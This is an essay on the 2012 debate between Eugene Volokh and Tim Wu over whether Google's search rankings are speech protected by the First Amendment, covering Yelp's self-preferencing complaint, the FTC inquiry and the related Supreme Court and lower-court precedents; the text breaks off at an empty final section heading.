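# Tim Wu and Eugene Volokh on whether Google search results are protected speech

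## The 2012 dispute and the law behind it

In 2012 two American law professors, Eugene Volokh and Tim Wu, disagreed in public over whether the US Constitution protects search engine results as speech. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, and courts have long applied it to a newspaper editor's choice of which stories to run. Volokh, writing for Google with the lawyer Donald Falk, argued that Google makes the same kind of choice when it decides which links to show and in what order. Wu answered that automated choices should not, as a rule, get the amendment's full protection. The question mattered in practice because federal officials were then deciding whether to act against Google over its treatment of competitors in search results, and the government has much less power to regulate a company's speech than its products.

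### Yelp's complaint and the federal investigation

Yelp, a website where customers review local businesses, was one of several specialised sites that accused Google of biasing its search results. Its chief executive, Jeremy Stoppelman, made the complaint to a Senate antitrust subcommittee on 21 September 2011. In *The Power of Google*, Stoppelman (2011) gave the example of a user searching for a barber in Madison, Wisconsin. He said Google would always put links to its own review service in the most prominent position, whether or not its algorithm had found that service the most relevant.

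This practice, in which a search engine places its own services above those of competitors, is now called self-preferencing. Google executive Marissa Mayer defended it openly in 2007, saying of the launch of Google Finance, "we did put the Google link first. It seems only fair, right?" Her colleague Schmidt (2011) answered a senator's question about the remark in *Response of Eric Schmidt, Executive Chairman, Google Inc*.

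Yelp's position in Google's results mattered a great deal to the company. Stoppelman told the senators in *Responses of Jeremy Stoppelman, Cofounder and CEO, Yelp! Inc* that about 75 per cent of Yelp's traffic came from Google in one form or another. His second complaint, separate from ranking, was that Google had copied Yelp's reviews into its own service without permission and, when Yelp objected, had offered to stop only if Yelp left the search index.

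Stoppelman wanted regulators to forbid Google to put its own products ahead of its competitors' in search results. Whether they could do so depends on whether a results page is an ordinary product or speech. Ordering a company to stop favouring its own goods is a fairly familiar antitrust remedy. But if a results page is speech, the same order is a government command about what a speaker must say first, and a court has to test it against the Constitution, which overrides any antitrust statute. Volokh and Falk (2012), in *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, wrote that search engines are free to highlight their own local review pages even if Yelp would prefer a higher place for itself. Google was preparing a defence on antitrust grounds too. Blackman (2012), in *When is software speech protected by the First Amendment?*, noted that the company had also commissioned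 a paper from Robert Bork and Gregory Sidak, who argued that its conduct was consistent with the antitrust rules.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, had begun the investigation by the summer of 2011. It ended on 3 January 2013, when the five commissioners voted unanimously to close the part that concerned search results. In the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013), the commissioners considered whether Google had changed its results page mainly to shut out competitors or to improve the product. After their staff reviewed more than nine million pages of documents, they concluded that the main purpose was improvement. Google had tested how inserting its own content affected the results and had moved that content down when it made them worse for users. Click data suggested that users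 benefited, and other search engines had adopted similar designs.

Some of the evidence counted against Google. For shopping queries, the company had pushed all but one or two price-comparison sites off the first page, and the demoted sites lost significant traffic. The commissioners thought this defensible because users then saw a wider range of websites on the first page. "The facts aren't there", FTC chairman Jon Leibowitz said of a search bias case, according to DW's *Google antitrust probe closed* (2013). The FTC did announce a concession on Yelp's second grievance, in which Google promised to let any website keep its content out of Google's specialised services without disappearing from the general results.

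The commissioners' statement does not contain the words "First Amendment". The commissioners closed the case on the facts, so nobody had to decide whether the free speech defence would have worked. In a letter to Google's lawyers, the FTC (2013) cautioned that closing the case was not a determination that no violation had occurred.

### The authors and the sequence of events

Volokh and Falk's white paper is dated 20 April 2012 and became public in early May. Volokh taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, and was already a well-known First Amendment scholar. He was also an academic affiliate of Mayer Brown, the law firm where Falk was a partner. When Volokh posted the paper on his blog, he told readers that Google had commissioned it and that he had written it "as an advocate, and not as a disinterested academic". The *Journal of Law, Economics & Policy* published it later that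 year. Readers should expect Volokh and Falk to read each precedent as broadly as they can, though the commission does not make their argument wrong.

Wu's answer, an op-ed titled "Free Speech for Computers?", appeared on the *New York Times* website on 19 June and in print the next day. Marquette University Law School's *Do Video Games Dream of Electric Speech?* (2012) noted that week that it was partly a response to the white paper. Volokh replied on his blog on 21 June with "Freedom of Speech and Information Produced Using Computer Algorithms", a title recorded in Tutt's *Software Speech* (2012). The following year, Wu discussed the case law in *Machine Speech*, a long article for the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*. He argued that courts already follow an unspoken functionality doctrine, under which they tend to deny free speech coverage to businesses that merely carry messages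 and to communications that work as tools.

Wu, a professor at Columbia, also had a history with the subject. He had coined the term "net neutrality" for the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. He joined the FTC as a senior adviser on 14 February 2011, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Tim Wu Named Advisor to Federal Trade Commission on Consumer Protection* (2011), and stayed for about a year. The agency's investigation of Google became public during that time. Columbia University's *Tim Wu Reflects on His Year Helping Shape Internet Policy* describes him as leading an internal working group on antitrust and privacy and taking part in public investigations of technology companies. The rest of his work there is confidential, so it is unknown what part, if any, he had in the Google inquiry. He had left the agency by the time he wrote the op-ed. He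 had also been a fellow at Google earlier in his career.

### Coverage and protection

At the start of his article, Wu distinguishes between coverage and protection, as free speech scholars commonly do. People often confuse the two when they say that something "is protected speech." Speech is covered if a court must test a law restricting it against the free speech clause, and covered speech is protected if it then prevails over that law.

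Much communication falls outside the First Amendment's coverage. Two competitors who agree on a price over the telephone only exchange words, yet a court will punish them for price-fixing without asking whether the law infringes their freedom of speech. When the First Amendment does cover a communication, the outcome depends heavily on which test the court applies. Strict scrutiny, the usual test for a law that singles out speech for its content, requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the government usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply to many laws that burden speech regardless of its content, requires only an important interest and a reasonably close fit, and the government often wins.

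For its free speech defence to succeed, Google would therefore have had to show first that the First Amendment covered search results, and then that it protected them. Volokh and Falk claimed both, arguing throughout that the First Amendment "fully protects" search results. Wu mainly disputed coverage.

### A newspaper, a parade and a cable system

Most of the law the two sides argued over comes from three Supreme Court decisions. In each case, a government had ordered a private party to carry someone else's message.

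*Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) arose from editorials that the *Miami Herald* printed in 1972 against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature. A Florida statute entitled any candidate attacked by a newspaper to a free reply, printed as conspicuously as the attack. The *Herald* refused to print Tornillo's replies, and he sued. His lawyers argued that a few owners had come to control the press and that ordinary citizens could no longer answer back. The justices set out that argument at length but unanimously struck the statute down. They held that choosing what goes into a newspaper, "whether fair or unfair", is an exercise of editorial control and judgment that the government may not take over. Editorial judgment in this sense means a speaker's choice of what to include, leave out and put first in a collection of material, including material by others.

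*Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) extended that rule beyond the press. A private veterans' council ran Boston's St Patrick's Day parade and turned away a group of gay, lesbian and bisexual Irish Americans who wanted to march behind their own banner. The Massachusetts courts ordered the council to admit the group under a state law against discrimination in places open to the public. The Supreme Court reversed, again unanimously. It held that a parade is a form of expression and that its organisers may decide which messages belong in it. The council had this right even though it had not composed the marchers' messages and had let in nearly everyone who applied. The ruling helps search engines because they also assemble other people's material, and Volokh and Falk add that a first page of results is far more selective than the Boston parade was.

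*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* had the opposite result. In 1992 Congress required cable television companies to reserve some of their channels for local broadcast stations, which it feared the companies would otherwise drop. The cable companies sued. In 1994 the Supreme Court agreed with them that a cable operator speaks when it chooses its channels, so the First Amendment covered the choice. But the justices chose intermediate scrutiny because they found that the statute applied regardless of what the stations broadcast. They also stressed that a single cable ran into most subscribers' homes, and that its owner could silence a competing speaker "with a mere flick of the switch". After sending the case back for more evidence, the Court upheld the statute in 1997 by five votes to four.

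The justices deliberately limited *Turner* so that it would not apply to newspapers. Even a paper with a secure local monopoly, they wrote, cannot stop its readers from picking up another publication. In *Hurley*, the Court added that cable could be treated differently because viewers saw the operator as a conduit, a business that carries other people's messages without selecting them or speaking through them. That is somewhat at odds with the holding that cable operators are speakers because they select channels, and it left lawyers on both sides some room to argue.

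Yelp's complaint fits neither model neatly. If Google is like the *Herald*, no agency can order it to move Yelp up the page, even if the ranking is unfair. If it is like the cable operator, a well-drafted rule against favoring its own services might be constitutional. Google cannot physically cut Yelp off, since anyone can type in Yelp's address or use another search engine. But a site that gets three-quarters of its visitors through Google depends on it more than a politician depends on one newspaper.

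### Search King and Langdon

By 2012 two federal trial courts had applied the First Amendment to search engines, and Google had won both times.

Search King, an Oklahoma company, ran a network that placed its clients' advertisements and links on websites that ranked highly on Google. Clients paid for this because a link from a highly ranked site raised the ranking of the site it pointed to. Google regarded the business as an attack on the integrity of its system and lowered the importance scores, called PageRank, that it gave Search King's own sites. Search King sued for interference with its contracts. In January 2003 the court refused to order Google to restore the scores, and in May it dismissed the case.

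The court reasoned that a PageRank is an opinion about a website's significance. American law generally does not hold speakers liable for opinions that cannot be proved false. In the May ruling, as quoted in Reason's *Google News* (2003), the judge saw "no conceivable way" to prove a PageRank false. The court therefore concluded that the scores were "entitled to full constitutional protection". Search King's lawyer had objected that Google held a patent on PageRank and advertised it as objective. In an online comment, he asked how one can "invent" an opinion.

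Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* (2003) identified the point on which Wu and Volokh would later disagree. The court had treated scores as opinions even though a computer produces them automatically and they do not directly reflect any person's judgment. But Google conceded that it had deliberately pushed Search King below the score its normal algorithm would have given, as Samson noted in *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*. The ruling is therefore better authority for protecting a human decision to demote a site than for protecting a program's unaltered output, although the judge's language covers both.

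Christopher Langdon's case was mostly about advertising. He ran one website that accused North Carolina officials of fraud and another about atrocities by the Chinese government, and he sued Google, Yahoo and Microsoft in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware because they would not run his advertisements. He also alleged that Google had removed one of his sites from its results, and asked the court to make the companies rank his sites "honestly". The judge dismissed these claims in *Langdon v. Google* (2007). He cited *Tornillo* and two cases in which newspapers had refused advertisements, and held that the order Langdon wanted would violate the companies' own First Amendment rights.

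That holding takes up a single paragraph, and Langdon, who had no lawyer, did not respond to the First Amendment argument. The judge had a separate ground for dismissal in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that shields online services from many lawsuits over their decisions to screen or remove content.

A trial court's ruling settles the dispute between the parties but does not bind any other judge, even one in the same courthouse. Other judges may follow it if they find the reasoning persuasive. Only the Supreme Court, or a court of appeals within its own region, can bind trial judges, and in 2012 neither had decided whether search results are speech. The two rulings also did not address the antitrust question that Yelp had raised, because Search King sued in tort and Langdon withdrew his antitrust claims before the judge ruled. Volokh and Falk opened their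 legal argument with both victories but based most of the paper on Supreme Court decisions.

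## Volokh and Falk: a search engine is a speaker like a newspaper

The published white paper is seventeen pages long and depends throughout on comparing search engines to older publications. People once learned about news, shops and local institutions mainly from newspapers, guidebooks and encyclopedias, and they now use search engines as well. Volokh and Falk argue that the First Amendment stops the government from telling those older publications what to print or where to print it, even in the name of fairness, and that it protects Google in the same way. They give eight reasons, although they announce seven, and then argue separately that antitrust law does not change the result.

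### How a search engine speaks

Volokh and Falk think a search engine speaks to its users in three ways. It gives them information the company has compiled itself, such as the entries on local businesses in Google Places. It reports on other people's pages by showing their titles and short excerpts. And it selects and sorts those pages, putting first the ones the company expects users to find most helpful.

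Few people would deny that a Google Places entry is speech, since it looks much like a guidebook entry. But Yelp complained about the order of the results, so Volokh and Falk mainly have to show that selecting and sorting are speech too. They compare them to a newspaper's decision about which wire stories go on the top half of the front page, and to a guidebook's decision about which restaurants to mention and how prominently. Their closest comparison is the Drudge Report, a news site that consists almost entirely of links to other people's stories. They admit that a newspaper prints the articles it selects while a search engine mostly points to them, but they don't think this matters, because both have to pick from thousands of items by judging what readers will find interesting and valuable. They reason that the government may not tell Google how to rank its results, just as it may not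 tell the Drudge Report how to rank its links.

The argument does not require Google to be part of the press. In a 1986 case, four justices applied *Tornillo* to a utility company that sent material to its customers. *Hurley* extended the same right to "ordinary people engaged in unsophisticated expression".

### Choices made through an algorithm

No editor at Google looks at the results for "barber in Madison" before a user sees them. Volokh and Falk say automation is unavoidable given the number of pages and variety of queries, and they give three reasons why it does not weaken Google's rights.

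Volokh and Falk start with the fact that people write the algorithms. Google's engineers decided, for example, that the number of links to a site from other sites was a good measure of its value, and the program applies that judgment to each query. They argue that the results are therefore the company's speech, just as the articles a newspaper's employees write or select are the newspaper's speech. Human judgment does lie behind the results, but it also lies behind every other program, including the one that controls a car's brakes, so authorship by engineers can't be enough to make a program's output speech. Volokh and Falk need another way to tell expression from machinery, which they try to supply later when they discuss aeronautical charts.

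Volokh and Falk also argue that courts value speech partly for what it gives listeners. Automation makes search results faster, more complete and more useful than anything a human staff could produce, so it should if anything strengthen the claim to protection. But this argument could also help Yelp if a rule against self-preferencing gave users better results. Volokh and Falk would then have to reply, citing *Tornillo*, that the speaker gets to choose even when a different choice would serve readers better.

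Finally, they point out that Google's critics were themselves alleging that Google employees had consciously chosen where to put the company's own listings. Yelp could hardly accuse Google of favouritism while maintaining that nobody at Google had decided anything. This is a good answer to Yelp, but it supports only part of the paper's conclusion. It applies to the placement of Google's own listings, and would also apply to the deliberate demotion in *Search King*, but not to the millions of ordinary rankings that no employee ever considered.

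### Facts, personalised results and other people's pages

Volokh and Falk argue that a power to reorder the results of a search for a barber would also extend to searches closer to the political debate that the First Amendment most obviously protects, such as "the best book about Mitt Romney" (the 2012 Republican presidential candidate) or "is global warming happening". They also cite the Supreme Court's 2010 statement that most everyday speech has no religious, political or artistic value but that the Constitution still protects it.

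Volokh and Falk also argue that the First Amendment protects a results page even though much of it is factual. Courts had applied the amendment to bestseller lists, recipes, lists of evicted tenants and the source code of computer programs. They add that the ranking expresses the company's opinion about which facts users should see.

Unlike a printed newspaper, search results also change with the user's query, location and search history. Volokh and Falk cite a 2011 Supreme Court decision that protected violent video games despite their interactivity, and add that personalised results are more valuable to the reader. Other people wrote most of the material in the results. On this point, Volokh and Falk rely on *Hurley* and compare a page of results to a newspaper's opinion page, which also prints only a few of the columns its editors could have used.

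Some critics argued that users had come to expect neutral results and that Google misled them by favouring itself. Volokh and Falk reply that Google never promised neutrality, and that such a promise would not have made it liable anyway. In 1986 the California Supreme Court rejected a suit over a book that the *New York Times* had left off its bestseller list, even though the paper said it based the list on computer-processed sales figures from about 2,000 bookstores. In 2010 a federal court likewise rejected a suit against the research firm Gartner, treating its product rankings as opinion even though Gartner had advertised their "ultimate objectivity". Search King's lawyer had made much the same complaint about PageRank, and these rulings suggest it was weak.

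### Aeronautical charts and a mushroom encyclopedia

The paper's hardest problem is that people use search engines to get things done. Volokh and Falk accept that some communications work mechanically, without any judgment by the reader, and that the government may have more power over those. Examples include a web page that infects a computer with a virus and a magazine perfume sample whose chemicals poison some readers. They say liability in such cases would probably be constitutional, but they don't claim that it is already the law.

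Aeronautical charts are more difficult, because courts have treated them as products even though they consist of information. The leading case, *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), arose after an aircraft flew into a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska, in September 1973, killing all six crew members. The crew had been using a chart, published by the private company Jeppesen, that showed the government's official procedure for approaching the airport by instruments. Obloy and Sharetts-Sullivan explain in *Exploitation of Intellectual Property by Electronic Chartmakers* that the court held Jeppesen strictly liable for a defective product even though the company had not been negligent. If search results are like charts, a court could regulate them like any other product.

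Volokh and Falk rely on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which the same federal appeals court refused to extend that rule to a book. Two people foraged in 1988 with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They cooked mushrooms that the book described as safe and became so ill that both needed liver transplants, according to Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*. They sued the publisher and lost. The judges held that the law of defective products applies to the physical book and not to the ideas in it. They said charts were different because they are "highly technical tools", closer to a compass than to a book about how to use one.

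Volokh and Falk say the difference lies in how people use each one. A pilot simply applies the chart, often quickly and with lives at stake. Someone reading search results has time to doubt them, compare them and ignore them. They conclude that a page of results is like the mushroom encyclopedia, and that the First Amendment applies.

This explanation does not fit the facts of *Winter* very well. The two foragers also acted on what they read, at the risk of their lives, and the court still treated the book as expression. Volokh and Falk also cite no evidence that people read search results sceptically. More importantly, both cases were about compensation for physical injuries. The *Winter* judges were interpreting the law of product liability and negligence. When they considered whether publishers have a duty to check their facts, they mentioned only "the gentle tug of the First Amendment".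 They did not have to decide whether the Constitution limits a rule about competition. The decision supports treating information differently from machinery, but it does not settle how much regulation of search engines that difference would rule out.

Lawyers still use *Winter* in disputes about computer-generated material. Tone, who writes for the free speech group FIRE, relies on it to argue that courts should not treat a chatbot's answers as defective products. He accepts that the argument is weaker when an AI system acts in the world instead of giving information.

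### The antitrust argument

According to the ABA Journal's *Law Prof Volokh Argues Google Has a Free Speech Right*, the news site PaidContent thought the paper was probably meant to prevent antitrust regulation of search results. Volokh and Falk accept that antitrust law governs a speaker's non-speech business practices, such as the licensing of content, but they argue that it may not control what a speaker says or how the speaker says it.

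Volokh and Falk begin with a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned for laws to hamper their competitors in trucking. The Supreme Court held that the campaign did not violate antitrust law, even though its purpose was anticompetitive, partly because reading the statute differently would have raised constitutional problems. But that case protected lobbying the government, which is rather different from ranking competitors for customers, so they need authority closer to publishing.

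They find it in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), although most of that decision went against the publishers. The Associated Press was a cooperative through which more than 1,200 newspapers shared news. Its by-laws forbade members to supply news to outsiders and made it very hard for a member's local competitor to join. A new morning paper in New York would have had to pay more than $1.4 million to join. The U.S. Supreme Court held that these by-laws violated the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, and rejected the newspapers' free press defence. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Constitution does not guarantee "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing".

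Volokh and Falk rely on a footnote in which Black added that the order did not force any newspaper to publish what its own "reason" told it not to. They conclude that antitrust law may break up a business arrangement but may not dictate content. The justices in *Tornillo* read the footnote the same way. However, *Tornillo* concerned a right-of-reply statute, so their remarks about antitrust orders were dicta, unnecessary to the result and not binding on later courts. Volokh and Falk also leave out the footnote's next sentence, in which Black wrote that newspapers that have decided to publish something may not then unlawfully combine to limit its circulation for their own financial advantage. Google could answer that it ranked its results without combining with anyone.

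That answer would not deal with *Lorain Journal Co. v. United States* (1951), in which a single newspaper broke the law acting alone. According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, the *Journal* reached 99 per cent of the families in its Ohio community. When a radio station opened, the paper tried to destroy it by refusing local advertisements from any business that also advertised on the air. The justices upheld an injunction against this and, according to the Free Speech Center's article on the case, found no violation of the freedom of the press.

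Volokh and Falk distinguish the case by the newspaper's reason for refusing the advertisements. The *Journal* objected only to the advertisers' dealings with a competitor, not to the content of the advertisements, so it was exercising no editorial judgment. They argue that a search engine, by contrast, is judging which page is more useful when it ranks one above another.

That line is sensible, but it is not obvious which side Google was on. If Google's staff thought their own local listings were more helpful than Yelp's, the choice was about content. If they would have shown the same listings lower down had Yelp not been a competitor, the conduct looks more like the *Journal*'s. Volokh and Falk treat all placement decisions as editorial. They have some support from lower courts, which had refused to let officials decide what goes into a newspaper even when economic power was the concern.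 In 1971 a federal appeals court refused to order a paper with an alleged "substantial monopoly" to run a film advertisement. Courts had also held that federal labour officials, who may regulate a newspaper as an employer, cannot make it keep publishing an employee's column.

### One click away

*Turner* was the precedent most useful to Google's critics, because the Supreme Court had upheld a law that made speakers carry other people's programmes. Volokh and Falk call it "the one case" in which the Court did so, although in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) the Court also upheld rules that required broadcasters to give airtime for replies. But in *Red Lion* the Court relied on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and websites face no such shortage.

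Volokh and Falk read *Turner* as a decision about the cable operator's physical control over what reached the home. They argue that Google has no such control because a dissatisfied user can reach Bing, Yahoo, a specialised search engine, a social network or a mobile app with "just a click of the mouse". On this reading, Google's market share is irrelevant, just as a newspaper's local monopoly was to the *Turner* justices. The 2024 federal ruling that Google had unlawfully monopolised search would therefore not defeat the argument.

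Volokh and Falk also deny that a search engine is a conduit, because people use it to have pages chosen for them and so assume that it judged each link worth showing. This seems right as a description of search, and it is probably a better reason for distinguishing *Turner* than the ease of switching. Anyone can leave Google with a click, but users who never see a page that Google moved down have little reason to leave. Volokh and Falk expect the market to correct skewed results, because users who notice them will go elsewhere and Microsoft was already advertising Bing's results as better. That would pressure Google to fix results that users can tell are bad, but it would do less for a competitor whose slightly better page users never saw.

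### What the argument means for Yelp

Volokh and Falk do not concede that Google favoured its own services, and they say that whether it did depends partly on what a "neutral" ranking would be. But they argue that Google would win even if it had. When newspapers began printing television listings, they did not have to consider whether this would hurt *TV Guide*, a magazine that sold them. Volokh and Falk say Google has the same freedom with its local reviews. If so, the FTC's inquiry into Google's motives would have been irrelevant, because an editor may choose unfairly. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because a newspaper that printed listings did not also control how most readers found *TV Guide*, whereas Yelp got most of its traffic through Google.

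Volokh and Falk treat any order about the content of search results as forbidden, and do not consider whether a narrow rule against self-preferencing could survive strict or intermediate scrutiny. They discuss only unpaid results, not the advertisements above and beside them.

They do not discuss Yelp's other complaint, that Google copied its reviews. Their concessions would make that complaint harder to dismiss on free speech grounds. Taking a competitor's reviews without permission is close to the licensing practices that they agree antitrust law can regulate. If Google removed Yelp for refusing to hand over its reviews, it would exclude pages for a reason unrelated to their value to readers, much as the *Lorain Journal* excluded advertisers.

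## Wu: a search engine is a tool, and the replies to him

Wu's op-ed of June 2012 argued that a company does not speak through the choices its computers make. He granted that Google resembles Socrates and the advice columnist Ann Landers in that people put questions to all of them. But Socrates died for his views, he argued, while computer programs are "utilitarian instruments meant to serve us", as Rottman quoted him in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Speech?* (2012). Wu thought the First Amendment existed to protect human beings from state censorship, and that it had strayed far from that purpose if companies could use it to shield "commercial automatons" from regulators.

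He also thought the line was easy to draw. His general rule was that automated choices should not get the amendment's full protection, and often should not count as speech at all. Blackman (2012), in *Should Computers Receive First-Amendment Protections?*, quoted this rule along with Wu's parenthetical exception that the question is different where a human makes "a specific choice about specific content".

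Wu's practical worry was about regulation. In an excerpt in Slashdot's *Free Speech For Computers?* (2012), he pointed to the antitrust and consumer protection officials who were looking at Google, and to the risk that Facebook's computers would share people's private information. If judges called such decisions speech, he argued, they would have to treat ordinary consumer laws as potential censorship, and companies would gain a "formidable anti-regulatory tool". He is right that the First Amendment would then apply to these laws, but courts could still uphold them, just as the cable companies in *Turner* lost even though they were speakers.

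Timothy B. Lee objected to Wu's exception in Ars Technica, writing that it seemed to give manual manipulation more protection than untouched results. He thought this made no sense. Yelp's complaint was that people at Google had deliberately put Google's own listings first. Lee wrote that Google's alleged sin was therefore "using too much human judgment, not too little". Under Wu's theory, the decision Stoppelman wanted regulators to forbid might have counted as speech, even though they could have supervised the millions of automatic rankings that nobody had complained about.

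### The people behind the program

Volokh replied on 21 June that nobody was claiming rights for computers, and repeated the white paper's point that the results are the speech of the people who write the algorithms. He answered Wu's worry about regulation by saying that the First Amendment often stops the government from overseeing what people communicate, even when officials say they are preventing unfairness. He called this "a feature" of the amendment, not a bug.

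The second answer works only if search results are speech, because people don't consider it a feature of the Constitution that it might obstruct a price-fixing case. Stanley (2012), in *Legal Responsibility As Computers Get More Unpredictable*, reports that Paul Alan Levy of the consumer group Public Citizen accepted that the results were the programmers' speech but thought antitrust law might still apply to them.

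Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked Wu's distinction. By Wu's reasoning, he wrote, a legislature could regulate films freely because a DVD player "decides" which images to show. Many video games are partly random, so their designers do not choose the specific content of any one session. In aleatoric music, such as John Cage's, the composer sets rules and leaves the notes to chance. Sanchez also imagined a blog that gathers and summarises human rights news automatically, and asked how many summaries its owner would have to correct by hand before the blog became speech. A programmer might have to avoid making the software so good that it no longer needed correcting.

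Sanchez then imagined the search engine's work being done by staff in a Bangalore office, who recommend websites by rigorously following a written list of criteria. He doubted that Wu would feel any differently about them. If Sanchez was right, Wu's real objection was to the kind of activity, not to the use of a computer. This seems to be the best of the early replies, and Wu's later article relies mostly on the argument Sanchez said he should have made.

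Rottman, who worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), contrasted search with satellite navigation, one of Wu's own examples. He argued that only a few routes connect two addresses, and that finding the quickest takes no human judgment once the program has data on traffic and roadworks. To rank web pages, someone has to work out what people are likely to find useful. He added the example of a program that uses its owner's known opposition to the death penalty to write a column against solitary confinement. He thought the First Amendment would surely protect the column. The example is persuasive, but search and navigation differ only in degree, since someone at the mapping company also decides whether drivers would prefer a quick route or a simple one.

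### A search for rhododendrons

Bruce Boyden shared some of Wu's doubts but did not accept his rule. In Marquette University Law School's *Speech by Proxy*, he objected to a step in Volokh's reply. Volokh began with a website that automatically collects stories about a scandal involving a "Senator Schmoe". The owner does not know which stories will appear but has chosen the subject, and Boyden agreed that this could plausibly be the owner's speech. Volokh then said that a program doing the same for any person or company the reader names is just as protected.

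Boyden thought this was a large leap. He asked what statement Google was making to him before he decided to search for rhododendrons. The engineers did their work long before he typed the word. Some of them may never have heard of the plant, and none of them knows what Google's software has just found out about it. He compared them to a person who points at a book he hasn't read and adopts the fifth full sentence on page 53 as his own.

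This is a good argument against treating each result as the engineers' statement about rhododendrons. It is weaker against the more modest claim that they have said in advance which qualities should put a page first, whatever its subject. A newspaper that prints a bestseller list also decides how to rank books before it knows the titles. Boyden also had to conclude that the parts of a video game scene that depend on the player's unpredictable choices were not the designer's speech, although the Supreme Court had protected games the year before without making that distinction.

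His objection barely applies to Yelp's complaint. Anyone at Google who decided to put Google's own listings first in local business searches knew what would appear and where, even without knowing the individual businesses.

Machine learning makes the objection harder to dismiss, because these systems find their own patterns in data. Stanley, also of the ACLU, noted in 2012 that neural networks can work even when their programmers do not understand why. He still thought the law should treat a program's output as the act of whoever controls the computer. Austin and Levy (2025) argued in *Speech Certainty* that courts should distinguish traditional algorithms from machine learning, and that protecting machine learning output would be a radical departure from centuries of First Amendment law. Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* describes an article that takes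 the opposite view, that the randomness in these models is a deliberate choice by their designers.

### From a talking cat to a car alarm

"Machine Speech" still denies that computers have rights. Wu compares computers to Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners collected donations from people who enjoyed hearing him speak. When the city of Augusta, Georgia, required the owners to get a business licence, they claimed that this infringed the cat's freedom of speech. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1983 because a cat is not a person. It added that even if Blackie had the right, he "can clearly speak for himself" and did not need his owners to assert it for him.

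But Wu now accepts that this does not settle much, because a court is more likely to treat a program's output as the speech of the program's creator. He therefore has to explain which creators speak through their programs, and he does so by distinguishing speech products from communication tools, rather than humans from machines. A speech product carries its maker's ideas or has been consciously curated by its maker. The designer of a modern video game, for example, speaks through the game. A communication tool performs a task for the user or helps the user communicate. The Royal Typewriter Company did not speak through *The Sun Also Rises*, although Ernest Hemingway may have written it on a Royal.

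His main example is the car alarm. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), a student had protested the Vietnam War by hanging an American flag upside down with a peace symbol taped to it. The Supreme Court held that this was speech because he intended to convey a particular message and viewers were very likely to understand it. A modern car alarm passes the same test, since an algorithm determines when it sounds and everyone in the street knows what the noise means. Wu thinks a test that gives constitutional rights to an alarm must be incomplete, and that the missing element is function.

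He borrows the idea from intellectual property law. A car engine might pass for a detailed metal sculpture, but copyright law does not protect its working design, because its maker shaped it to power a car. Judges developed the rule partly to stop companies from using a law for purposes it was never meant to serve. Wu argues that the unspoken functionality doctrine plays a similar role in free speech cases.

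It applies first to conduits, such as couriers and telephone companies. Wu adds the law schools in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which had restricted military recruiters' access to students in protest at the armed forces' policy on gay service members. Congress passed a law to withhold federal money from such schools, and the Supreme Court upheld it. The Court held that the law regulated what the schools did, not what they said, because a school "is not speaking" in any relevant sense when it hosts a job interview, and observers were unlikely to mistake the recruiters' message for the school's own.

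The doctrine also applies to tools, whose information performs a task. Besides the aeronautical charts that troubled Volokh and Falk, Wu lists contracts and wills, and he cites the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's example of saying "kill" to a trained attack dog. He would also include navigation software. A woman sued Google after she followed its walking directions onto a freeway and a car hit her. Google argued that the directions were protected speech. The court avoided the question, but Wu thinks it should have ruled that they were not.

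The case law on tools gives Wu weaker support than his confidence suggests. As his own footnotes show, the courts that held chartmakers liable never ruled on a First Amendment defence. In *Brocklesby* the judges declined to consider one because the company had not raised it at trial, and the courts in the other cases Wu cites did not analyse the point. Their silence may mean that nobody thought the amendment applied, as with contracts, or that the lawyers forgot to argue it.

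Wu is more convincing about the word "opinion", on which the *Search King* court had relied. A will ranks the dead person's relatives and friends, and an automatic gearbox could be said to hold an opinion about when to change gear. In 2011 a federal court in New Mexico also refused First Amendment protection to the credit ratings in a case before it, although a credit rating, much like a PageRank, is a score that a company gives to someone else's product. Wu argues only that calling a selection an opinion does not settle whether it is speech, not that such a selection can never be speech. He adds that the *Search King* judge did not need to decide the constitutional question, because ordinary tort law entitled Google to defend the integrity of its search engine.

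### The index and the newspaper

Wu replies to the newspaper analogy that an editor selects and endorses the articles in the paper, and has usually commissioned them. Readers therefore say, "Look what *The Washington Post* said about X yesterday." Google indexes a mass of existing pages, and if a search leads someone to an interesting website, nobody credits Google with the site's content. Wu would classify Google's sorting as conduct, like the law schools' hosting of interviews.

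He adds that Google disclaims legal responsibility for the pages it links to, and has repeatedly used statutory immunities to defeat lawsuits over them. Here he draws on Pasquale and Bracha's *Federal Search Commission?* (2007), which argues that the First Amendment does not prevent the government from regulating how search engines manipulate their results. The version published in 2008 observes that search companies facing complaints about listed sites "claim merely to be the infrastructure or platform that delivers content". A company does look opportunistic if it says this in one case and calls itself an editor in another.

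Google may still be right both times, because the immunity covers other people's information and the free speech claim concerns Google's arrangement of it. Google can decline responsibility for what a page says about barbers while taking responsibility for placing that page third. It is also doubtful that the free speech claim requires endorsement, since the Supreme Court did not demand it of the parade organisers in *Hurley*. Wu does not discuss that case, which is a serious gap because Volokh and Falk relied on it for this point. He does discuss *Turner*, but cable operators do not endorse every programme they carry either.

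Goldman, in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines*, complained that the earlier article was mainly about search companies deliberately suppressing a particular site by hand. Regulators have the best reason to act in such cases, but these are also the cases in which Wu, in his op-ed, was most willing to see a human speaker. He can resolve this difficulty with the functionality doctrine, since a person's decision about how a tool works may still be a decision about a tool.

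### What Wu concedes, and Yelp's case

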